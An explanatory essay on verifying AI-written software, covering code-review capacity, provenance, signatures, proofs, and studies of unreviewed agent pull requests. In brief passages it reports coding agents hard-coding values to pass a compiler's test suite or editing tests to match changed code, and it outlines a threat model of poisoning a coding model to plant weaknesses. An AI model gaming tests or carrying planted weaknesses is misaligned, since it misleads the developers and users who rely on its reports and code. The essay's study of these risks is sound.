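# Verifiable components and trust in software written with AI

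## What needs checking when AI writes software

For most software, some people write the code, others review it, and machines turn it into a running program and deliver it to users. Review used to depend on an experienced engineer being able to read code faster than a colleague could write it. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that coding agents have ended that advantage. A coding agent is an AI model, together with the program that runs it, that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes. It can produce a thousand lines of code while a person is still reading one paragraph.

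If people cannot read all the code that AI writes, they need other grounds for relying on it. One approach is to build software from verifiable components. A component is a part of a system with its own boundary and interface, such as a library, a service or a build tool. It is verifiable to the extent that someone who does not trust its maker can establish where it came from and how it behaves. The same approach applies to AI systems themselves, since a model's weights are also a file that some process produced.

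### How much code AI now writes

In April 2026, Google (2026) reported that 75% of all new code in the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic's figures are higher. In June, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company's model, Claude, wrote 80% of its production code. By September, Claude's share of code contributions had passed 90%, according to a stock market filing covered in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026).

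Other estimates are lower, but they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. On average, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined proposed changes in a million open-source repositories and found that the share with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. That count misses changes where an agent's involvement left no trace, so the true share is probably at least 10%.

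None of these numbers measures quality. A share of lines counts a line in a settings file the same as a line that checks a password, and it rises whenever agents write more code than the job needs. Osmani cites data from GitClear, a company that measures developers' work, in which daily users of AI produced about four times as much code as non-users. The daily users' productivity had risen by only about 12% from a year earlier, and GitClear's Bill Harding attributes part of that rise to stronger developers being more common among the AI users. The gap between the two figures is not a reliable measure of the review problem, though Osmani treats it as one, because the first compares users with non-users and the second compares users with their earlier selves. The figures are still a good reason not to judge the value of code by its volume.

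Half a year after the 75% announcement, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in the same month Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that the company now tracks productivity and quality instead.

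There is less direct evidence on quality, and it conflicts. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 open-source changes co-authored by AI with 150 written by people alone. According to Osmani, it found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted changes. AI World found that maintainers were rejecting a smaller share of agents' proposals than before, and inferred that the proposals were not necessarily worse. But acceptance is weak evidence of quality, because it depends on how closely maintainers look, and they merge some changes unread as review queues grow.

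### From request to running software

For example, users of an imaginary photo service want to upload a whole album as one compressed file. A product manager writes a request, and a developer hands it to a coding agent. The agent writes a decompression routine, which expands the compressed file back into photos. It also adds one dependency, an open-source library from outside the company that reads the list of files inside an album.

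Requests do not have to come from a person. CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind, looks for security flaws in existing code and writes patches for them. In the first six months of building it, Google DeepMind (2025) sent 72 fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

The way code is written has changed the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change within the company. Until 2023, people typed the code. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later agents wrote and edited whole files. Now agents also run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Several agents may therefore have written the photo service's decompression routine, with no human author.

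Once the code runs, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers examine before anyone merges it into the codebase. The developer can see which lines the agent added and removed, but usually not the reasoning behind them, because, as Osmani points out, the tools discard it once the change is complete. A reviewer then has to guess why the agent picked this library over another. The dependency is also easy to overlook, because it takes up only a line or two of the pull request, even though it may add thousands of lines of code that nobody at the photo service has read.

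Agents also help with review. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, reports that an agent is involved in more than one in five reviews on its platform. Osmani has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, reads the dangerous ones carefully, and makes the decision to merge. Tests follow the review or run alongside it. They are programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Agents write many of the tests too, and Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to the code, because an agent may change what the program does and then change the test to match.

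After the merge, nearly every step is automated. A build service collects the source code and the library, and a compiler translates them into an artifact (any file that a pipeline produces or consumes). A signing step attaches a digital signature, and a release step uploads the signed artifact to a server. The photo service's machines then download, install and run it. An agent with permission to run commands can also act at this stage, by editing the build instructions or starting a release.

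An AI agent that adds a new library will normally have installed it on the developer's machine, to test the code it has written, before opening the pull request. Code from strangers has therefore already run inside the company by the time a reviewer first sees the library's name.

### Provenance and correctness

The artifact at the end of this chain needs to be checked for both provenance and correctness. Its provenance is the record of its source, its author or agent, and the process that built it. People use this record to check that the artifact is the file its label names, from the expected source and build. Checking correctness means checking that the artifact does what it should. People often use the word "trusted" for both, but passing one check doesn't show that the artifact would pass the other.

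Heartbleed shows that code can be flawed even when its provenance is good. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. One programmer introduced it by mistake. De Moura recounts in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that it went unnoticed through two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. The affected sites were running the genuine library, so an administrator who checked the signature on the release would have correctly confirmed its origin and still installed the flaw.

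The opposite case is code with unusually strong evidence of correctness. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs about them, had Claude convert the compression library zlib into Lean. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and decompressing the result returns the original. Suppose the photo service downloads a compiled file that carries this library's name. The theorem is true of Morrison's source code whatever the file contains, but someone may have built the file from an altered copy or from different code, and rereading the proof would not reveal that.

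The two questions are connected because evidence of correctness always concerns a particular version of the code. A reviewer read one version of the decompression routine, and the tests ran on one version. Provenance lets the photo service apply those findings to the file its servers run. Without it, the company may be running a different program from the one that was checked.

This distinction matters more when AI writes the code. De Moura, who created Lean, describes an adversary who plants subtle weaknesses in everything a coding model writes, either by poisoning its training data or by breaking into the service that supplies it. He gives no instance of such an attack on a coding model. If one happened, the provenance record could be accurate in every detail, including the agent, repository and build, even though the code contained the planted weaknesses.

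### Kinds of evidence

Most provenance checks rely on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to find two different files with the same hash. People can therefore check whether two large files match by comparing their hashes.

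A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a key. The signer keeps a private key $k_s$ secret and publishes a matching public key $k_p$. To sign a file $m$ with hash $H(m)$, the signer computes

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_s, H(m)),$$

and anyone can then compute $\mathrm{Verify}(k_p, H(m), s)$, which comes out as either "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, someone with access to the private key signed a file with this hash. The calculation cannot show whether the signer had read the file, or whether the key was in the hands of a thief. An attestation puts the same method to wider use: it is a signed, machine-readable statement about an artifact or a step in its production, for example that a given build service made this file from that source.

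Every check also has a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the result to be trustworthy. It is often larger than it looks. Suppose the photo service's developer downloads the new library from a web page and compares its hash with the one listed on the same page. The trusted base includes the web page as well as the hash program and the developer's computer. An attacker who can replace the file on the page can also replace the hash, and the comparison will still succeed.

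The main kinds of evidence differ in who can repeat the check and in how much that person has to trust.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can recheck it | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading | That a reader found no fault in the code | Anyone with the source and the time to read it again | The reader's skill and attention |
| Tests | Correct results on the inputs tried | Anyone with the code, the tests and a computer | The expected results, the test program and the computer |
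| Signatures and attestations | That a key holder vouched for this exact file | Anyone with the public key | The signer's honesty and care with the key, and the way they obtained the public key |
| Rebuilding | That this source gives this artifact | Anyone who can recreate the build environment, if the build gives the same bits each time | The compiler and other tools that both builds share |
| Proof | That the code meets a precise statement of its task, for all the inputs that the statement covers | Anyone with the proof and a program that checks it | The checker, the statement itself and the translation from source to artifact |

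Tests are easy to repeat, but repeating them only checks the same cases again. Parallel agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and it can compile the core of the Linux operating system well enough to start it. But De Moura faults the compiler for containing values that the agents wrote directly into the code to satisfy the test suite. Those tests would still pass if someone reran them. The photo service runs a similar risk if its tests consist of fifty ordinary albums, because they would not include a small file crafted to expand until it fills the disk.

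Proof covers far more inputs and requires less trust in the author. Lean's kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid, is a few thousand lines long, small enough for people to audit completely. The AI that found the proof is outside the trusted base, so its reliability does not matter. People still have to check what the theorem states. Morrison's theorem covers data produced by the library's own compressor, but the photo service's albums come from other people's phones and laptops. The theorem gives no guarantee for those files, which matters most if a file is malicious, so the service would need a different theorem.

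Of all these, reading is the hardest for an outsider to recheck. A signature check gives the same result on any working computer, whereas an approval in a review system records only that somebody approved the code. Google's phrase "approved by engineers" could mean anything from a close reading of every line to a quick glance. By Anthropic's own figures, which Osmani repeats, 16% of the company's pull requests received a substantive review before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Anyone who relies on an AI reviewer's verdict still has to trust the reviewer, much as they would a person. Osmani also warns that when the author and the reviewer are models from the same family, they are likely to miss the same mistakes.

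## Measuring whether review keeps up with code generation

Approvals do not show how closely anyone read a change. To know whether review is keeping up with AI-written code, a team therefore has to estimate its review capacity, the amount of change its reviewers can examine to a given standard in a given time. When more changes arrive than that, either the changes wait or the standard drops. People notice the waiting because it delays their own work, but they are less likely to notice a drop in the standard, because it shortens the queue.

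### What to measure

Suppose that $\lambda$ pull requests arrive each day, that each takes $s$ hours of a reviewer's attention, and that the reviewers have $c$ hours a day between them. Their load is

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda s}{c}.$$

Reviewers can keep up with incoming changes if this value is below 1. Above 1, they fall further behind every day unless the team adds reviewers, turns changes away or spends less time on each one. Few teams record $s$ or $c$ directly, but they can use proxies from the history of each pull request.

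| Measure | What it tells a team | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals: pull requests opened per week | How much work is reaching reviewers | Authors can split one change into ten |
| Change size: lines and files changed | How much there is to read in each request | Renamed or machine-generated files add lines that need little reading |
| Wait: from the request to the first human response | Whether a queue is forming | A quick "will look later" stops the clock |
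| Active review time: from the first human response to approval | How much discussion and rework a change needs | It includes hours when the reviewer is waiting for the author |
| Share merged with no human review, or with an approval and no comment | Whether the standard is slipping | A reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add |
| Reverts: merged changes that someone later undoes | Faults that people find quickly | Teams often repair a fault with a new change instead |
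| Incidents traced to a change | Faults that reached users | They are rare, and may surface months later |

Automated accounts can distort most of these figures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that bots left about 38% of all review entries at the company it studied. If a bot comments within seconds, a measure that includes bot comments will put the wait for review at a few seconds too. The paper therefore times reviews using the first response from a person other than the author.

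A team also needs measurements from before it adopted coding agents, because its engineers' impressions are unreliable. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from Assembled, a software company where Wang is chief technology officer. Engineers there kept reporting that they felt much faster. They were writing more code and opening more pull requests, but they were merging only slightly more, and the median wait for a first review had risen from 3.5 hours to over 16.

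The number of merged pull requests is easy to collect and looks like a count of finished work, and it was a useful warning sign at Assembled. It is unreliable as the only measure, though, because it also rises when reviewers stop reading the code, and a manager who makes it a target gives them a reason to do that.

### How waiting grows

Once reviewers are busy, waits grow faster than arrivals. The simplest model in queueing theory has one reviewer who takes changes one at a time, while the gaps between arrivals and the length of each review vary at random. The mean time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is then

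$$T = \frac{s}{1-\rho}.$$

A hypothetical reviewer at the photo service has five hours a day for reviewing and spends half an hour on each pull request. Six arrive a day, so her load is 60%, and the mean time is 2.5 times the length of a review. Then her colleagues adopt coding agents and arrivals rise by 35.7%. Her load rises to 81%, and the mean time more than doubles, to 5.4 times the length of a review. A second reviewer with the same hours used to receive eight requests a day, a load of 80%. His load is now 109%, so his backlog grows by about 17 changes every 20 working days. Their average load is 95%, which looks manageable even though he is overloaded, so it's better to calculate the load separately for each reviewer or each part of the codebase.

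The 35.7% comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a study by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used records of code, tasks and calendars from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering work. Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same months at firms that had not. Their results changed as the dataset grew. Jellyfish summarised an early version, which covered 500 companies, as showing faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped. By August 2026, with data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton had identified code review as the bottleneck for firms that use agents.

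Another revision of the paper, in November, covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in a newsletter article, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change.

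Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. If reviewers had spent the whole active review period reading, review labour would have more than doubled, because that period grew by 58.5% per change and the number of changes grew by 35.7%. For much of the longer active period, therefore, the author was probably revising the change or the reviewer was doing something else.

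The labour figures may also explain why waits grew less than in the photo service example, where the wait for the first reviewer to start nearly triples. Real firms moved people from coding into review. They can only do this up to a point, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. An engineer from another team or a new hire would need time to learn the code before adding much capacity.

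AI reviewers have not removed the review queue so far. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in the November data had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a wide survey with interviews of 24 developers who review heavily. Developers said AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may be the most eager to try an AI reviewer. Extra review capacity may also attract extra work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that people opened substantially more pull requests in the first month after open-source projects switched on GitHub's Copilot reviewer.

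### Changes that nobody reads

A company can let more changes through review instead of letting them wait. This happened at a mid-sized company that He and colleagues studied, which sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company gave the researchers its records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

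It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, relative to developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred for all developers at once in early 2026, and their method can't determine whether it came from better models or something unrelated to AI. Adoption was also voluntary, so some of the estimated gain may reflect productive developers choosing to use AI more.

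Company-wide, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level because there were more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The number of lines of code per reviewer more than doubled.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without commenting stayed at around half.

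For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 drew a written comment from a reviewer and 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period. About 65 of those 310 drew a comment, and 99 had no human review. Reviewers were doing more substantive work, but the number of pull requests with no human review had grown about ninefold. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which did not show either change.

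The effect on code quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it supports little more than that. A growing volume of changes dilutes the revert rate, and neither measure captures outages or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains and a different strain on review.

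Public repositories give a broader but less detailed view. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.6% were reviewed only by other agents, and the remaining 15.9% had some visible human involvement.

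The difference almost vanished when Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people. In those projects, people took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. The kind of project therefore seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote the change, and many open-source projects reviewed little before agents arrived.

But in those reviews, about 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted a silent approval as no review, because they could not tell from their data whether someone had read a change and clicked "approve" or had never opened it. The share of agents' pull requests that no person looked at is therefore at most 84%, which is the share with no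 visible human participation. That 84% includes pull requests that only other agents reviewed.

Deciding who counts as a reviewer is even harder when an agent writes the code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests and 30.5% of its human ones with no human review. When someone did review an agent's work, it was most often the person who had asked for it. That person is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but otherwise the code has had no independent review. The developer at the photo service who asked for the album feature probably knows what it should do, but never thought to mention malicious files and so may overlook the same risks from them as the agent.

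*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of the accepted pull requests involving an agent, compared with 57.6% of the accepted human ones. A team that wants to know how much independent review it gets should therefore record separately who requested a change, who read it and who merged it.

What a researcher can see also depends on the tool. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports on a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests written by agents. Human feedback or correction was visible in 59% of those from GitHub's Copilot, but in only one of the 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may be careless, or they may settle everything with the agent before opening the pull request, which would leave no trace of their review there.

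### How much of the extra code reaches users

Even if reviewers examined every change properly, more code would not mean proportionally more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains from AI through successive stages of production, using the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's internal records of who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Matching within the same year would have been riskier because many developers who appear not to use AI have tools that the records miss.

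In one study, autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. With all three, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

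Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model. At each stage, people have to work on the output of the previous stage, such as by reviewing it or combining it with other work. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is very large, extra code can replace human attention almost completely. If $\sigma$ is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra code on its own adds nothing. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

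For a simple illustration, let $X$ be the amount of code arriving at a stage and $H$ the human effort there, with equal weights. The exponent in the model is $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, which equals $-3$ when $\sigma$ is 0.25, so output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,X^{-3} + 0.5\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

When code $X$ and human effort $H$ both equal 1, output $Y$ is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Doubling the code again raises output only to 1.25, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26, because human effort is now the scarce input. With the code at 2, doubling human effort as well raises output from 1.21 to 2.

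The ceiling depends on the weights as well as on $\sigma$. If code had a weight of 0.9 and human effort 0.1, doubling the code would raise output to 1.68 times its starting level, and unlimited code would raise it to 2.15 times. The equal weights used here are only for illustration, so the 26% is not a forecast. But whatever the weights, as long as $\sigma$ is below 1 and people are still needed, faster code generation alone cannot raise output past some limit.

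The estimate of 0.25 is more fragile than the model because it treats the fall from one stage to the next as a shortage of human effort, and there are other explanations. A team that ships every month makes twelve releases a year however much code it writes. One of the steepest falls in the data comes between pull requests and projects, but a developer can do far more work on the same project without running into a bottleneck. The model's calculations also hold human effort fixed at the later stages, whereas Chen and Stratton found that firms moved people into review.

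Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, where much of the paid reviewing happens. Two of the three researchers are paid research consultants for Microsoft, according to the paper's page at the National Bureau of Economic Research. Still, they found a similar pattern in quite different data. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they checked, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. Review can't explain that result on its own, since people may not want the extra apps.

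Chen and Stratton use their model to project software output over the next five years. Woodruff reports that if review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Both numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the gap between them is a strong financial argument for making review faster.

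### Is review failing or doing its job?

Woodruff argued in an essay that most teams respond to large volumes of code by approving it with little real review, and that they ship more software that breaks more often. He withdrew both claims two days later, after reading Chen and Stratton's revision. At the firms they studied, reviewers took longer and wrote more comments, and the number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff now says review is heavily loaded but still works as a safeguard, which would make a longer queue a sign that people are still checking.

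He notes that pull requests rose 35.7% while completed tasks rose 13.7%, an increase that was only borderline significant, and attributes the difference to reviewers catching faults and sending changes back. That probably explains some of the difference, since Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. But developers may also be making more pull requests for each task, or finishing work that nobody had logged as a task. Some of the changes may also still be waiting for review.

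The unchanged bug reports are also ambiguous, because reviewers may have caught the extra faults or there may have been few to catch. Woodruff himself cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

The case that review is failing rests on He and colleagues' company, where written comments covered a shrinking share of the code, and on what engineers say about their own workplaces. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. It found that 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Another 45% called review capacity their biggest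 bottleneck, but this figure deserves some caution because the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells a remedy for that problem.

The two accounts may be compatible if the size of the increase matters. Chen and Stratton's firms had about a third more pull requests on average, which they could partly handle by moving people into review. The company that He and colleagues studied had three times as many. Reassigning engineers could not plausibly have covered that, and the company turned to automated approval. People there had still not become careless about the AI-written changes they did review, which drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of the same size and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. The evidence so far suggests that human review still works where it happens but reaches a smaller share of the code as volume rises. Two studies with different measures are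 not enough to show at what volume a company exceeds its capacity for human review.

Data on incidents would help settle the question, but neither study has it. In Chen and Stratton's 21 interviews, one engineer described outages from AI-generated changes, after which the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve such changes. A team can collect better evidence about itself by finding the change responsible for each incident, noting whether a person had read it, and comparing the result with the share of all changes that people read. If unread changes make up 30% of merges but cause 60% of incidents, merging them unread was a mistake. Equal shares would be harder to interpret, because reviewers usually give most of their attention to the riskiest changes, which would cause more incidents under any system.

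Without such data, a company can't easily tell whether review has improved or only become faster. Smaller changes and better tests shorten the time to approval, but so does approving more changes automatically or setting reviewers a deadline. As Woodruff points out, the dashboard looks the same in either case, and the difference may take months to appear.

### Open-source maintainers

A company with a long review queue can pay more people to review, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, called maintainers, to decide what goes into the code. A stranger can now produce a plausible change in minutes, and a maintainer still has to work out whether it is right. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, while 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Reviewers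 also complained of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. These results may overstate the problem, since people who volunteered for the survey may be more annoyed than most.

Even useful contributions can overwhelm reviewers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) was an effort to find security flaws in important software before attackers could. The company used the model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them, confirming that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

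By then, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It reported some without fully assessing them because the maintainers preferred to see the reports early.

Maintainers may have been able to handle more than the one serious flaw in seven that they had patched, because many of the reports were recent and developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also expects that it missed some patches, because projects sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. There were also delays before reports reached maintainers. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws, and about 4,450 of the model's most serious findings had not yet been carefully assessed.

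Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using a related Anthropic tool with a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They didn't have to coordinate disclosure with strangers or wait for volunteers. That suggests the slow part of the open-source work is getting someone with authority over the project to check and accept the patch, rather than writing it, which AI can do.

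Some projects have started to limit the contributions they receive. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) covers 44 documents that take a position on the future of the pull request, 12 of which propose restricting who may submit one. GitHub now lets a project cap the number of open pull requests from people without permission to change its code, with exceptions for trusted contributors. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. These limits protect maintainers' time, but they do nothing about flaws already in the code and may keep out a newcomer who has found one.

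## Dividing a system into parts that can be checked separately

A team can also make better use of its reviewers by reducing how much they have to check. If the photo service is one large program in which any line can affect any other, a reviewer has to understand most of it before she can approve a small change. She can often check just one component if the service is divided into components with clear boundaries, relying on what people have already established about the rest. Whether that is safe depends largely on design decisions made before the code is written.

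### Designs that make checking cheaper

One aim is to shrink the trusted base. The photo service has to check whether a user may open an album. If each page of the site contains its own check, an agent that edits any page can expose private photos. Designers can instead put the check in one component with a narrow interface, which takes a user, an action and an album and returns "allow" or "deny". Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a language called Cedar for writing these access rules. Developers keep the rules apart from the rest of the application, so people can audit them separately (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, *How We Built Cedar*, 2024). Reviewers still have to confirm that every page calls the component and enforces its decision.

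The decompression routine needs different treatment because it handles files from strangers. Designers can run it in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what a program can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, they give the routine only the access its task requires. It has to read one uploaded file and write to one temporary folder, but it doesn't need the network or the photo database. An attacker who takes control of the routine with a malicious album still can't reach anyone else's photos, and reviewers can confirm this from the sandbox's settings without reading the whole library. However, the routine could still return corrupted photos, and the sandbox is now part of the trusted base.

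Sandboxes also tend to have gaps. For *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), Mukhopadhyay and Nalla had to run unvetted code from public repositories. They switched off the network, blocked access to the home directory and stopped each run after three minutes. But they installed the code's dependencies outside the sandbox, because installation needs the network. A coding agent that installs a library to test its own work can create the same gap.

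The choice of programming language also affects how much code reviewers must check for memory errors. In C, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, which is how Heartbleed leaked secrets. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent this, except in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, so reviewers can look for such errors in a few marked places instead of everywhere.

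Limiting the size of a change helps if it keeps the change within one component. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes a way to take advantage of this in systems that run across several machines, by combining detailed specifications of the modules that have changed with rough ones of those that have not. Researchers used it to find six severe bugs. Teams can also limit changes to a running system. After an outage in October 2025, AWS decided to cap how much capacity a single load balancer (which spreads traffic across servers) can remove when health checks fail. Limiting lines of code protects less, because a single line can change who has access to every album.

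No team can gather the strongest evidence for every part of a system, so it makes sense to require more for the parts whose failure would do more harm. Critical aerospace software in the United States needs tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A company can define risk tiers and list the required checks for each. At the photo service, a new colour scheme might need one approval, while a change to decompression might need a specialist's review and a day of tests on random files. Companies can also score the risk of individual changes, as Meta does.

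The person or agent proposing a change should not choose its risk tier, because a "low risk" label would be the easiest way to avoid the checks. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla make the risk classification a mandatory check with its own signed record, tied to the system's intended use. If a team submits a high-risk system as low-risk, the submission does not match the record and the release gate blocks it.

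### Contracts between components

To check one component without reading the others, a reviewer needs to know what the others guarantee. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For code that runs from start to finish, computer scientists write this as a Hoare triple, $\{P\}\,F\,\{Q\}$, which means that if condition $P$ holds before $F$ runs, condition $Q$ holds afterwards. For example, if $x > 0$ and the program sets $y$ to $x + 1$, then $y > 1$.

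Suppose that at the photo service $F_1$ unpacks an album and $F_2$ makes a thumbnail of each photo. Their contracts combine by the rule

$$\frac{\{P\}\,F_1\,\{R\} \qquad \{R\}\,F_2\,\{Q\}}{\{P\}\,F_1;F_2\,\{Q\}}.$$

If both statements above the line are true, so is the one below it. Two people or agents can therefore check the components separately, as long as they agree on $R$. Here $R$ might be "every file in the folder is a valid image". If the unpacker guaranteed only that every file name ended in ".jpg", both components could meet their contracts and the service could still crash on a text file with that ending. But a reviewer could find the mismatch by comparing two short statements, the unpacker's guarantee and the other component's requirement.

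Writing the contracts is hard when an agent wrote the code and nobody knows exactly what each function is for. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) has an AI model infer each function's contract, partly from the code that calls it. A contract inferred only from the function itself may repeat the function's mistakes. For instance, the C compiler that Claude wrote has a function that recognises C keywords. To save time, it rejects any word that does not start with one of 16 characters, so it misses "nullptr". The model treated this restriction as intended when it inferred the contract from the function alone. When it used the calling code, the contract covered all keywords and exposed the bug.

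Ding and colleagues found 522 new bugs this way in systems of up to 143,000 lines that developers had already tested. Checking each system took no more than two days. The method tries to confirm each suspected bug with a test. It cannot guarantee that no bugs are left, because an AI model does the reasoning in ordinary language. In a preliminary experiment, the model correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. The method does not yet handle concurrent code, in which several parts run at once.

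### When guarantees do not combine

De Moura writes that if each component's contract is backed by a proof against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction". The rule for $F_1$ and $F_2$ supports this claim when one component runs after the other, but components that run at the same time often depend on each other.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use two tiny programs to illustrate the difficulty. One repeatedly copies the value of $d$ into $c$, and the other copies $c$ into $d$. Both values start at 0. The first program guarantees that $c$ is always 0, assuming that $d$ is always 0, and the second guarantees that $d$ is always 0, assuming that $c$ is. When the programs run together, both values stay at 0. The reasoning is circular but sound, because a program can break this kind of guarantee only at a particular moment. Whichever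 program broke its guarantee first would have done so while the other's guarantee still held, which its contract rules out.

Now suppose each program instead guarantees that its value will eventually be 1, assuming the other program's value eventually will be too. Both programs still meet their contracts, since each would copy a 1 from the other if one ever appeared. But when they run together, both values stay at 0 forever. Neither program violates its guarantee at any particular moment, because each can keep waiting for the other.

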